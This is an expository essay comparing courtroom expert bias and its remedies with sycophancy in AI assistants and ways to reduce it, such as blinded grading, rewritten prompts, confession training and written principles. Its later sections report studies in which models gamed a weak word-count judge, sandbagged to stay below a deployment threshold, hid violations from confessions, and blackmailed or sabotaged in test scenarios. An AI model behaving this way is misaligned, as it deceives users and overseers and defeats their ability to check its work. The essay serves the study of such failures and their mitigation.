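A neutral expert's mistake can do more damage than a partisan's, because judges and jurors have less reason to suspect it. Cecil and Willging asked judges whether the outcome had been consistent with the appointed expert's advice, and only 2 of 58 said it had not. One judge told them, "To appoint an expert is to decide the case." In another judge's asbestos cases, the jury agreed with the court's expert about the plaintiff's illness 13 times out of 16.

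These figures don't prove that anyone deferred too much. The experts may have been right, and judges mostly appointed them when the parties' evidence was poor or evenly balanced, so any credible opinion would sway the outcome. Twenty-one of the judges added that the expert's opinion was not the only factor, or even the main one. Cecil and Willging also cite a 1991 experiment by Brekke and colleagues, in which mock jurors gave a court-appointed expert no more weight than one hired by a party. Tennessee still takes the risk seriously. According to Tennessee Courts' *Rule 706*, judges there generally can't appoint experts of their own choosing on issues that a jury will decide.

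Deference to court-appointed experts matters more because they are not reliably neutral. Judges often found these experts through personal and professional contacts, and one judge warned that "in most fields, there is no neutral." An expert with no client can still belong to a school of thought that favours one side. It is also not well established that working for a court changes how experts handle evidence. In Otzipka and Volbert's experiment, the court's experts did not differ significantly from the experts for either side in the evidence they stressed.

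The word "independent" can also mislead. *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts* (Robertson and Yokum, 2012) describes a study of radiologists in asbestos cases. Those working for plaintiffs' lawyers found abnormalities 95.9% of the time, while a panel of "independent" radiologists commissioned by defence lawyers found them 4.5% of the time.

### Experts who do not know who is asking

In *Blind Expertise*, Robertson (2010) proposed borrowing a method from medical research, where doctors often don't know which patients received the real drug. A litigant who wants a *blinded expert* pays an intermediary in advance. The intermediary chooses a qualified expert, for instance at random from a list, and sends the case file to the expert, who gives an opinion without being told which side asked for it.

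Choosing experts at random and not telling them who the client is addresses selection as well as drift, because the lawyer can't pick a friendly expert and the expert can't knowingly favor the client. Without random choice, lawyers can often find a friendly expert by looking at track records instead of interviewing ten candidates. Robertson's *The Problem of Biased Experts, and Blinding as a Solution* cites a study of doctors who often testified about brain injuries at birth, which found that only 21% of them divided their work roughly evenly between patients and defendants.

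If the blinded expert's opinion is unfavourable, the litigant can keep it secret and hire an ordinary expert instead. Without this low risk, litigants might never try the procedure. But a litigant who uses a favourable blinded opinion in court must disclose to the jury every other blinded opinion they bought on the same question.

Robertson argues that blinded experts would mislead courts less often than a single appointed expert, even if they were no more accurate. If experts are wrong 5% of the time, a single appointed expert would mislead the court in one case out of 20. Now suppose that each side privately consults one blinded expert and reveals only a favourable opinion. The court would hear a wrong opinion without a right one beside it only if both experts were wrong, which would happen in one case out of 400 if their mistakes were independent.

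In a further 9.5% of cases, exactly one expert is wrong. Either both sides then have a favourable opinion and the two cancel out, or neither side has one to show, so the experts neither help nor mislead the court. The advantage shrinks if experts tend to make the same mistakes, as people with the same training may.

Jonah Gelbach, another law professor, thinks some litigants would still buy several blinded opinions. If jurors knew that experts in some field were often wrong when they found against a patient, a patient's lawyer might expect the jury to discount an unfavourable opinion and ask for another in the hope of a favourable one. Robertson replies that nobody knows such error rates for most expert testimony, including most medical testimony. Both agree that full disclosure would keep the jury from being misled.

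The procedure also depends on a file that doesn't reveal the client. If it contains the tenant's own photographs and a summary of her complaints, an expert can easily guess who is asking. Other details can influence an opinion too. Robertson describes research in which the same fingerprint examiners reached different conclusions about the same prints when they were given different information about the case.

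### What jurors make of a blinded expert

Robertson and Yokum tested whether blinding would help a litigant win by showing 275 mock jurors an online video of a staged medical malpractice trial. One medical expert testified for each side. The researchers randomly presented the patient's expert, the doctor's expert, or neither as blinded. Some jurors also heard the judge explain what blinding meant.

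When neither expert was blinded, 46% of jurors found the doctor negligent. Jurors found a blinded expert more credible, and using one roughly doubled a side's odds of a favorable verdict. Starting from 46%, that would mean about 63% finding negligence when the patient had the blinded expert and about 30% when the doctor did. Average damages rose or fell by more than $100,000, depending on which side had the blinded expert. Robertson and Yokum conclude that using a blinded expert could be a sensible strategy even without special instructions from the judge.

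The experiment measured how persuasive a blinded expert is, not how accurate. The researchers had written negligent care into the case, so the doctor's blinded expert made jurors less likely to reach the right verdict. A real blinded expert might rarely have given that opinion. But jurors who trust the "blinded" label are relying on the intermediary to choose the expert fairly and not reveal which side requested the opinion.

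*Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses* (2016) extended this research to group deliberation and criminal trials. Blinded experts again seemed more credible and strongly influenced what juries discussed, though the facts of the case and jurors' cultural values also mattered a lot. In a criminal trial, a blinded expert for the defence made acquittal more likely, but a blinded expert for the prosecution had no similar effect on the verdict.

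Murrie and Boccaccini's staged consultation is evidence that blinding would improve the opinions themselves. If the experts had never met the lawyer, the two groups' scores could have differed only by chance, though blinding couldn't have corrected a mistake that both groups made.

### Graders who did not ask the question

A paid annotator, like a court-appointed expert, has no stake in the dispute. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models, and the assistants trained on them, will be more sycophantic when the people who wrote the questions, rather than paid annotators, choose between the answers.

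A stranger might also favour an answer that agrees with the user, because it seems kinder or because the stranger happens to share the user's mistake. But users who grade answers to their own questions already hold the mistaken belief.

Take the user who thinks muscle can turn into fat. Suppose that people who believe this choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time, and people who don't choose the correction 80% of the time. If users who hold the belief grade the answers to their own questions, they will choose agreement 80% of the time. If outside graders do the grading and 30% of them hold the belief, the group will choose agreement 38% of the time, so the reward will favour correction. But if 60% of them hold it, the group will choose agreement 56% of the time, and the reward will favour agreement. Outside graders therefore give less protection against mistakes that more people believe.

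Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture, and nobody seems to have published a direct test. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' comparison of Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF is not a substitute, because neither collection relied on outside graders. In both, the people who chose between the answers had usually written the messages themselves. The two groups may have differed in how much they cared about the answers, since HH-RLHF's crowd workers were paid to write their messages and the Arena visitors were not.

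In a proper test, the people who asked a set of questions and a group of strangers would choose between the same answers. Researchers would train one reward model on each group's choices. They could then measure how often each model gives the higher score to an answer that agrees with a false belief.

Outside graders also have a drawback, because they often know less than the user about what the question meant and whether the answer worked. A tenant who has been to her hearing, for example, knows how well the advice worked there, which an annotator can't tell from reading it.

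### Hiding the user's opinion from the grader

A stranger grading the tenant's conversation can still see what she hopes to hear. A developer could hide this by removing "scratches are normal wear and tear" from her message before the grader reads it. The grader would then see only the question of whether a landlord can charge for dog scratches, and the assistant's answer.

The training formula shows how blinding graders could help. Suppose the starting model wrongly calls the scratches ordinary wear in 40% of its answers to tenants and 20% of its answers to landlords. If graders can see who is asking and give one extra unit of reward to the answer that suits that person, training at strength 1 changes these error rates to 64% for tenants and 8% for landlords. If blinded graders instead give the extra unit to the correct answer, the rates fall to 20% and 8%.

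Blinded grading doesn't make the assistant neutral, though. The odds of the wrong answer were about 2.7 times as high for tenants as for landlords both before and after training. A grader who can't tell tenants from landlords rewards the same answer equally for both, so training can't increase the bias, as measured by this ratio, or remove it. This is a serious limitation because much of an assistant's agreement with users precedes approval training. An agreement penalty could reduce agreement further, but unlike blinding, it requires a way to detect when the user is wrong.

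The assistant's answer can also reveal the user's view. For example, "You're right, and I'm sorry he's treating you like this" shows what the tenant believes and how she feels about it. The developer would have to edit out such phrases or have the assistant write an answer that doesn't address anyone.

Language models used as graders may need blinding as much as human graders do. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral. Each model wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 controversial topics. All four then rated their agreement with each of the 4,800 statements under ten conditions. In one condition, the researchers gave no information about the author. In the other nine, they attributed the statements, often falsely, to a source such as another model or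 a person from a particular country.

When the models didn't know the source, their average agreement with one another's statements was above 90%. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. DeepSeek's agreement fell by about 6% overall and about 24% on international relations. It scored one statement in favour of Taiwan's sovereignty at 85% when told the author was "a person" and at 0% when told the author was a person from China. It explained that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle.

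Most of the effects were much smaller. Telling the models that another language model had written a statement changed average agreement by less than one percent. The experiment shows that a model's rating of the same text can change with a detail that has no bearing on whether the text is right. It isn't evidence of sycophancy, because the named source was the text's author, not a user waiting for an answer, and the models often rated statements lower because of the source.

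Hiding the source also did not remove every bias. With the author hidden, DeepSeek's average agreement with Grok's statements on Taiwan was only 56%, compared with 92% for its own. A model with no information about the client can still react to the content, as a blinded expert with strong opinions might.

### Turning the user's assertion into a question

A product can also hide the user's opinion from the assistant itself, without further training. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested this on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Ask Don't Tell*. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions with no clear answer, such as whether couples who share a native language have stronger bonds. They then turned each into ten assertions, which varied in how certain they sounded, whether they began with "I" or "the user", and whether they affirmed or denied the claim.

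GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 scored every answer from 0 to 15 for sycophancy, including excessive agreement, flattery and avoidance of disagreement. Answers to assertions scored 24 percentage points higher on average than answers to questions, which scored close to zero, and the scores rose as the user sounded more certain.

Dubois and colleagues then tried several ways of handling assertions. The simplest was to tell the model not to be sycophantic. In the one-step method, the model rewrote the assertion as a question and then answered it, so it had to disregard an opinion it had already read. In the two-step method, one model rewrote the assertion and passed only the question to a second model, which was in the position of Robertson's blinded expert.

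The estimates in this table are on a log-odds scale, so the difference between two of them shows how much the odds of exceeding any given sycophancy score changed.

| How the model received the assertion | Estimate | Reduction in the odds of a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| As the user wrote it | 1.13 | – |
| With an instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 | 46% |
| After rewriting it as a question (one step) | 0.16 | 62% |
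| As a question from another model (two steps) | –0.55 | 81% |

Hiding the opinion worked better than telling the model to resist it. Research on experts similarly found that instructions to be fair or to consider alternatives did little. In a separate comparison, changing "I believe" to "the user believes" reduced the odds by only about 21%. That change leaves the opinion in the prompt and only makes it sound less personal.

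The scores probably exaggerate the benefit, because a question contains no claim to agree with, which leaves less room for sycophancy. The questions also had no right answers, so Dubois and colleagues couldn't test whether the rewritten versions led to more accurate advice. The graders were two of the three models being tested. But the two rewriting methods and the plain instruction all started from the same assertions, so the comparison between them is more convincing than the size of any one effect.

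A question can still reveal what the user wants, as in "Scratches are normal wear, right?" or "Which drug should I ask for to treat this?" when a drug isn't the right treatment. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) found that people seeking treatment advice from chatbots often asked leading questions, many about potentially inappropriate treatments. Rewriting can also introduce its own bias. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) describes work by Braun, who rephrased classification tasks as requests for agreement and found that models leaned toward "no".

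### Written principles and answer keys

A developer can have a model score answers against written principles instead of asking people which answers they like. Shapira and colleagues think their results support this approach, because explicit rules don't have to inherit annotators' biases. A useful principle might be that an answer about the deposit should get the same score whether the tenant or the landlord asked for it.

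The principles work like the instructions a judge gives an appointed expert, and they can be just as one-sided. A grader told to value social harmony may reward agreement with a user who is wrong, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues found. Any bias in how the grader interprets the principles will also affect every answer it scores, so the problem of relying on a single joint expert recurs on a much larger scale.

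Adding a second model as a grader may not add much independent judgment. The four models in Germani and Spitale's experiment came from different companies but agreed with most of what the others had written. They may have agreed because the statements were sensible, but if all four make the same mistake, using the other three as graders will not correct it.

Some answers can be graded without the grader's opinion. The dataset for *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) pairs questions that have known answers with false statements from users. One question is whether Naypyidaw is the capital of Myanmar, and the user writes, "I live in Yangon and Yangon is the capital." The right answer is yes with or without that statement. An automatic check against the answer key does not take the user's opinion into account.

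Automatic checks are the most reliable protection where available. Shapira and colleagues point out that if a check rewards a wrong answer, the fault lies in how someone specified it, not in a human preference for agreement. Such faults do occur. For example, Wen and colleagues' programming model learned to write incorrect programs that passed two easy tests.

A reliable check on answers to one kind of question may also do nothing to improve answers to another. OLMo 3's agreement with users' stated opinions rose most during the training stage that rewarded checkable answers. Few of the tenant's questions have checkable answers. A developer could write an answer key for the thirty-day deadline, but not for how a particular judge will view a scratch.

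### When the answer depends on the user

Blinding does little harm when the user's opinion has no bearing on the right answer, as with a question about the capital of Myanmar. It is riskier when a tenant asks about her deposit, because the right advice depends on where she lives, when the landlord's itemised list arrived and what scratched the door. If an intermediary cut her message down to "Can a landlord charge for scratches?", the assistant might wrongly tell her that it depends on whether the scratches are ordinary wear, when her mention of her dog would have settled it.

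Ranaldi and Pucci (2026), in *Learning Multilingual Agentic Policy to Control Sycophancy*, observe that much of a language model's usefulness comes from adapting to the user. They train a model to decide when to adapt, challenge the user or defer, rather than hiding the user from it. The model keeps the information about the user, but it is also exposed to the opinion it is supposed to judge.

An intermediary could try to pass on facts and withhold opinions, keeping "the list came after two weeks" and deleting "he has no right to keep my money". But "the scratches are shallow" is harder to classify, because the tenant may be reporting what she saw or arguing her case. The landlord might describe the same door as badly gouged.

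Removing a user's legal opinion doesn't make her account of the facts neutral. *DLawBench* (2026), which tests language models in simulated legal consultations, found that they could adopt the client's version of events and then use real legal knowledge to support it.

In other messages, the user's opinion is part of the request and can't be removed separately. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a study of sycophancy in personal advice, gives the example of someone who asks how to approach a difficult coworker. The user assumes that the coworker is the problem. An intermediary that deleted "difficult" would hide that assumption, but also what the user wants help with.

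Sycophancy may be most common where a user's opinions are hardest to separate from their circumstances. An assistant can't say much about a marriage, for example, without knowing how the person asking sees it. In a 2026 analysis that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

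An answer may also need to address the user's opinion. If a tenant thinks that scratches are ordinary wear, a good adviser will explain why a court would probably disagree. An assistant blinded to her view might give the correct rule without correcting her misunderstanding, and she might not notice that the rule defeats her argument.

Showing the assistant the opinion later could reduce this drawback. One copy of the model would answer from the facts alone, and a second copy would then read the tenant's full message and explain that answer to her. It could correct her misunderstanding and choose a suitable tone, but would have to give a reason if it changed the conclusion. Dubois and colleagues' two-step method covers only the first half, so we do not yet know whether the second copy would keep to the answer once it knew what the tenant wanted to hear.

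## Duties of candour and disclosure, for experts and for assistants

Blinding keeps experts from knowing whose interests their opinion will serve, but courts usually let experts know who is paying them and rely on other safeguards. American rules require experts to disclose the payment arrangement, and English rules put the expert's duty to the court above the duty to the client. Developers have tried similar measures with AI assistants.

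### What American experts must disclose

In US federal civil cases, Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a retained expert to write a report, which the other side receives before trial. The report must give all the expert's opinions and the reasons for them. Under the U.S. Code's *Rule 26*, it must also include the facts or data the expert considered and any exhibits that support the opinions. U.S. Reports' *Rules of Civil Procedure* adds the expert's qualifications, publications from the past ten years, and pay for the case. The expert must also list every case in the past four years in which they testified as an expert, at trial or in a deposition (questioning under oath before trial).

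Because the duty covers material the expert "considered", an expert who reads an inspection report that hurts the client and then sets it aside still has to list it, and the other side can ask why it was set aside. This gives some protection against selective evidence, but only for material that reached the expert. The expert doesn't have to list an inspection report that the client's lawyer never sent.

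The list of past cases lets the other side count how often the expert has testified for plaintiffs and for defendants. It leaves out cases that settled before the expert testified, and most lawsuits settle.

Much of the contact between lawyers and experts stays secret. Rule 26 protects drafts of the expert's report and most communications between the lawyer and the expert, according to Practical Law (2021), a legal information service. The exceptions are communications about the expert's pay, facts or data from the lawyer that the expert considered, and assumptions from the lawyer that the expert relied on. Before this protection began in 2010, lawyers and experts often avoided putting anything in writing, and some clients hired a second expert just so their lawyer could speak freely with an expert.

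Secrecy about what experts and lawyers discuss can hide the best evidence that an expert's opinion has drifted. Suppose an expert's first draft describes the scratches on a tenant's door as damage, and the final report describes them as ordinary wear. The landlord's lawyer would want to know what the expert and the tenant's lawyer discussed between the two versions, but usually has no right to find out.

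Even full disclosure might not expose the bias. In Murrie and Boccaccini's staged consultation, reports that fully complied with Rule 26 would have listed the same pay and material for both sides, despite the gap between the two sides' scores.

### The English duty to the court

The modern English duty owes a lot to a dispute over the *Ikarian Reefer*, a ship that ran aground off West Africa in 1985 and caught fire. The owners claimed on their insurance, and the insurers argued that the owners had arranged both the grounding and the fire. Mr Justice Cresswell, who tried the case in 1993, thought the trial had taken longer because some of the experts misunderstood their role, so he listed their duties. Experts should give an independent and unbiased opinion and never act as advocates. They should state the facts and assumptions behind the opinion and not leave out important facts that count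 against it. If they change their minds after the two sides have exchanged reports, they should tell the other side. The Court of Appeal later reversed his decision about the ship but approved the list.

The Civil Procedure Rules of 1999 turned the main idea into a general rule, and the accompanying practice direction borrows some of Cresswell's language. *What are the rules for experts in court proceedings*, by the accountancy firm Menzies, quotes the practice direction's requirement that expert evidence be "uninfluenced by the pressures of litigation". The practice direction also requires experts to summarise the range of opinion where specialists disagree, and to give reasons for their own view. Under guidance from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, experts must still use reasonable skill and care on the client's behalf and follow their profession's code.

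There is little evidence about whether the duty changes experts' opinions. In St John's Chambers' *Experts and Lawyers Working Better Together* (2019), barristers who work with medical experts say the rules were meant to end the "guns for hire" approach and have been "largely but not wholly successful". They are well placed to notice an improvement, but they offer no measurements. The 1999 rules also gave judges more control over expert evidence, including the power to order a single joint expert, so even a clear change after 1999 would not show that the duty caused it.

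Nobody seems to have run an experiment comparing practising experts with and without an overriding duty. Short's experiment with a reminder of duty comes closest, but it was too small to detect a modest benefit.

Specific duties are easier to follow than a general duty to be impartial. An expert can list the facts against their own opinion without first noticing their bias, and a reader can check whether the list is there. But in Sauerland's experiments, asking students to list points on both sides did not remove their bias, so such lists may do more to inform the reader than to change the expert's mind.

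### When disclosure makes advice worse

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all policies on conflicts of interest include disclosure as a remedy, though the policies otherwise vary widely. Disclosure should work if listeners discount biased advice by the right amount and advisers don't respond by becoming more biased.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found problems with both assumptions. Participants guessed the value of coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Each guesser got advice from someone who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. The researchers told some of the guessers about this conflict of interest.

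Advisers who were rewarded for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Those with an undisclosed conflict suggested about $20, and those with a disclosed one suggested about $24. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. They guessed less accurately and earned less than guessers who didn't know about it.

Cain and colleagues give two reasons why disclosure made the advisers more biased. The first is strategic, since advisers who expect guessers to discount their figure can start with a higher one. The second is moral licensing, where people feel freer to do something wrong after doing something right. After disclosing, an adviser may feel that the guesser has had fair warning.

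Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, found further evidence for both mechanisms and again found that listeners discounted too little. Showing listeners biased and unbiased advice side by side helped. The unbiased figure gives them some idea of how large the bias is, which they can't learn just from knowing that the adviser is biased.

In experiments published in 2013, Sunita Sah and colleagues found that disclosure could also increase the pressure on people to follow advice, even while lowering their trust in it. Refusing the advice after a disclosure can look like an accusation. A tenant may feel less of this pressure with a chatbot than with a doctor.

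These experiments may exaggerate the problem, because real advisers have reputations. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy added reputation to the coin-jar experiment and concluded that compulsory disclosure could still make matters worse, and might be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) review this disagreement and argue that the positive results often don't carry over to real life. They think disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose.

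That criticism matters for expert witnesses, whose bias is often unintentional. A juror who learns that the defence paid an honest-looking psychologist $5,000 has no obvious reason to conclude that the psychologist's score is three points too low. The prosecution's psychologist has probably disclosed a similar fee, so the disclosures do little to help the juror choose between the experts. But the people in the coin-jar experiments had to interpret the disclosure alone, whereas in court the opposing lawyer reads it first and can use it to prepare questions.

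### What an assistant could disclose

Each of the main disclosures in Rule 26 has a rough counterpart for the assistant that advises the tenant.

| Disclosure by an expert | Counterpart for the tenant's assistant |
|---|---|
| Opinions and reasons | Its conclusion about the scratches, how confident it is, and the rule that supports it |
| Material considered | Legal sources, and anything the product supplied about the tenant from her profile or earlier chats |
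| Testimony in the past four years | The developer's figures on how often the assistant agrees with users who are wrong |
| Pay | What the developer rewarded during training |

The material used for an answer is the easiest item to disclose. An expert may forget having read a document, but software can record every page and every line of a user's profile that went into the model. This record would show what the model received, but not what affected the answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that profiles can make assistants more agreeable, but a tenant who reads "This answer used your profile" can't tell whether her profile changed the answer.

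If the model is asked what influenced it, its explanation may be wrong. It would be more reliable to generate the answer again without the profile and show the tenant both versions if the conclusions differ. She would then have something like the side-by-side comparison that helped listeners in the 2011 coin-jar research. The second answer would take more computing, and it wouldn't be neutral if the model also had a slant that didn't depend on the profile.

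The English duty to summarise the range of opinion suggests another disclosure. A developer could train the assistant to end legal advice with the strongest points for the other side. In the tenant's case, these would be the rule about pets and the timely arrival of the landlord's list. A reader or an automatic grader can easily check that such a passage exists, but it is harder to check that it contains the strongest points. An assistant rewarded for pleasing the tenant could learn to fill it with weak ones.

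Stated confidence is useful only if it is accurate. If an assistant tells a thousand tenants that they each have an 80% chance of winning, about 800 of them should win. Developers can check this on questions with known answers, whereas few expert witnesses have a record that could be checked this way. But good results on those questions wouldn't guarantee that the assistant's confidence is accurate about how a particular judge would rule on a particular door.

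Disclosing the assistant's equivalent of an expert's pay is less promising. A notice that the developer trained the assistant partly on users' approval would be true of every answer, so it wouldn't help the tenant tell a slanted answer from a sound one. The coin-jar experiments also suggest that she would make too little allowance for any slant.

The notice could even make the assistant more biased if the people rating its answers in training could see it. In the earlier cheap-talk example, the assistant did best when the tenant's estimate of how much she would recover was 10 percentage points too high. If the notice leads raters to take 5 points off every figure, the figure that earns the most approval is 15 points too high. Training could teach a model to make this adjustment without any strategy or feeling of moral licence. A notice added after training wouldn't have this effect. Nobody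 seems to have tested either kind.

### A separate report that earns reward only for honesty

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) describes a way of training a model to report its own failures in reports called *confessions*. After answering the user, the model receives a further instruction to write a confession. It lists the instructions and goals that its answer should have met, assesses whether the answer met each one, and describes any uncertainties or difficult judgments.

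OpenAI rewards the answer for correctness, helpfulness, style and other qualities, including what users tend to prefer. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a task therefore keeps whatever reward it got by cheating, and gets more for admitting it. An expert witness who admitted to slanting a report, by contrast, would probably lose future work and might lose the fee.

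In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why a model might not learn to fool the second reward model too. Suppose a model given a hard programming task has a 10% chance of writing a program that works, and a 50% chance of fooling the tests with one that doesn't. It gets more reward on average by cheating. When the model then has to confess, a false report might also fool the second reward model half the time. But a true report only has to show how the program cheats, which is easy to write and verify. If the second reward model accepts true reports more than half the time, they get more reward on average than false ones.

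OpenAI tested this idea with a deliberately weak judge that was bad at counting. The tasks specified how many words each sentence should have. The model learned to write a number such as "(12)" after a sentence, whatever its real length, and the judge often accepted it. During training, the model's answers became less accurate while its confessions became more accurate, even though the same weak judge scored both. By the end, the confessions reported nearly all of the model's failures.

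In a wider set of tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That figure seems to be a share of all answers, including those that followed the instructions. If the model broke its instructions in 20% of its answers, for example, it would have failed to admit 22% of its violations.

Confession training also changed how clearly the model admitted to bad behaviour. Barak and colleagues compared confessions from before and after a later, improved version of the training. When the model had behaved badly, it was more likely after training to state that it had failed a specific objective, whereas before training it more often said it was unsure. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. The model had read that its developer would not deploy it if it scored above 50%.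 After training, it often admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it was trying to stay below the limit.

### Where confessions would miss partisanship

Confessions work best on deliberate violations. According to OpenAI, almost all of the missed confessions came from confusion, when the instructions were unclear or the model did not realise that it had made a mistake. Partisanship can be deliberate or unknowing. Liang and colleagues' shop assistant contradicted its own table of product features, so a confession could point to the table. But an assistant whose training had shifted its assessment of the law might report in good faith that its answer to the tenant was balanced, as would an expert who had unknowingly come to favour a client.

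Confessions can also miss omissions, because a confession covers only the objectives on its list. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might confess honestly to questions they ask, "but not to questions we did not know to ask for". To catch selective evidence, a developer would probably need to ask whether the answer left out anything that would hurt the user's case. In its announcement, OpenAI mentions tests of cheating, scheming, broken instructions and invented facts, but no test of whether a model admits to taking the user's side.

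A follow-up experiment by Barak and colleagues is discouraging on this point. They gave a monitoring model either the main model's confession or its written reasoning, called its chain of thought. In some tests, the monitor had to judge whether a hint or a bias in the prompt had influenced the answer, which resembles judging whether the tenant's opinion did. The monitor often did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought, though adding confessions helped in some cases. The researchers note that they had designed confessions to report violations, not influences.

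But chains of thought may become less useful. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI also found that confessions worked even when the model had written out no reasoning.

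A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, doubts that honesty will always be easier than lying, because checking a model's report that its answer is fine can be as hard as checking the answer. The critic expects confessions to help while models are bad at predicting which lies they can get away with, but to help much less with far more capable systems. The difficulty of checking already affects the tenant's question. A judge can easily verify "I left out the rule about pets", but it would have to know the law to verify "I left out nothing important".

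### Written principles in place of an oath

A developer can write down how a model should behave and train it to behave that way, but can't threaten it with contempt of court, as a judge can threaten an expert.

OpenAI sets out its principles in its Model Spec, first published in May 2024. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only an explicit instruction can override, and that the model should also avoid sycophancy by default. This closely matches the difference between an adviser and an advocate. If the tenant asks for a persuasive letter, she has given an explicit instruction, but if she only makes clear that she hopes to win, the assistant should still answer objectively. OpenAI also promises to optimise answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time users spend without benefit.

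Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on explaining why Claude should behave in certain ways. It forbids Claude from creating false impressions, including through technically true statements and selective emphasis. Mr Justice Cresswell similarly told experts not to omit facts that could count against their opinion.

A written rule doesn't guarantee that an assistant will follow it, as ChatGPT's behaviour in 2025 showed. In February, OpenAI released a much longer Model Spec. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* reported at the time that the company wanted ChatGPT to be less sycophantic. Two months later, OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update. Rewarding the model based on users' ratings probably made it less likely to follow the written rule.

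OpenAI gives several reasons why its models don't fully follow the Model Spec. Training can lag behind changes to the text, and it can't cover every situation. It can also accidentally teach a model behaviour that conflicts with the text, or teach it to give right answers for reasons that lead to wrong answers elsewhere. The company now tests its models on examples covering as many of the Spec's statements as possible. Newer models comply better, although a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by rules written after their release.

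### What happens when developers train on principles

The best evidence that written principles can affect behaviour comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested older Claude models in fictional situations where they could reach their goal by doing something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time.

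The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 similar situations in which an assistant behaved well, which reduced the rate only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, and to about 1% with a larger set of such examples.

Training on a different kind of example, in which the assistant advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, produced the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth as much text. Claude wrote each answer, then revised it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. A model trained on the unrevised answers still misbehaved 19% of the time. Training on the dilemmas also improved the results of a broader audit more than training on the test-like situations did.

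In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. The benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Models that could recall more of the constitution also tended to behave better, so they had not merely memorised it. But the models still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what they themselves believe.

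None of this work measured sycophancy. A model that has learned not to blackmail anyone might still assure a tenant that scratches are ordinary wear. The result about reasons is still relevant because the most effective examples showed an assistant giving careful advice to someone who wanted to do something questionable. A similar set of examples could show an assistant explaining to users why their legal position is weak.

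Anthropic's later experience was less encouraging. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. So an assistant could learn to correct tenants' mistakes about the law but still give flattering feedback on a user's novel.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had more success with specific problems. They had AI agents devise training methods against ten kinds of failure, including sycophancy and deception. The best methods also reduced these failures on a test the agents hadn't used, in long simulated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods did better than those from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. This is consistent with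 Lindsey, because reducing one measurable fault across several tests is easier than giving a model a character that holds in every situation.

It is also unclear what happens when principles and rewards conflict. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their methods can't replace good reinforcement learning, and don't claim the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Approval training can create this kind of conflict when raters prefer answers that agree with them.

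A developer could test it by taking two copies of a model and teaching only one that a user's hopes shouldn't change the answer. The developer would then train both copies the same way on users' ratings and have each advise the tenant and the landlord about the same door. If the copy taught this principle still favoured whoever was asking as much as the other copy did, then teaching it the principle would have been no more effective than telling a biased expert to be fair.

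## Opposing experts, cross-examination and tests of reliability

Courts impose duties and disclosure rules on experts, and they also test experts' opinions after they are formed. A judge can exclude an opinion that rests on a poor method. If the judge admits the opinion, the other side's lawyer can question the expert in front of the jury and call another expert who disagrees. AI researchers have built counterparts to some of these tests, mostly by having models argue in front of a judge.

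### The judge's check on methods

For much of the twentieth century, many American courts admitted scientific testimony if specialists generally accepted its methods. The Supreme Court replaced this test in federal courts with *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), which required trial judges to examine the methods themselves. They could ask whether a method had been tested or peer reviewed, how often it gave wrong results, whether standards governed its use, and whether specialists accepted it. In 1999 the Court extended this duty to testimony from engineers and other experts who aren't scientists.

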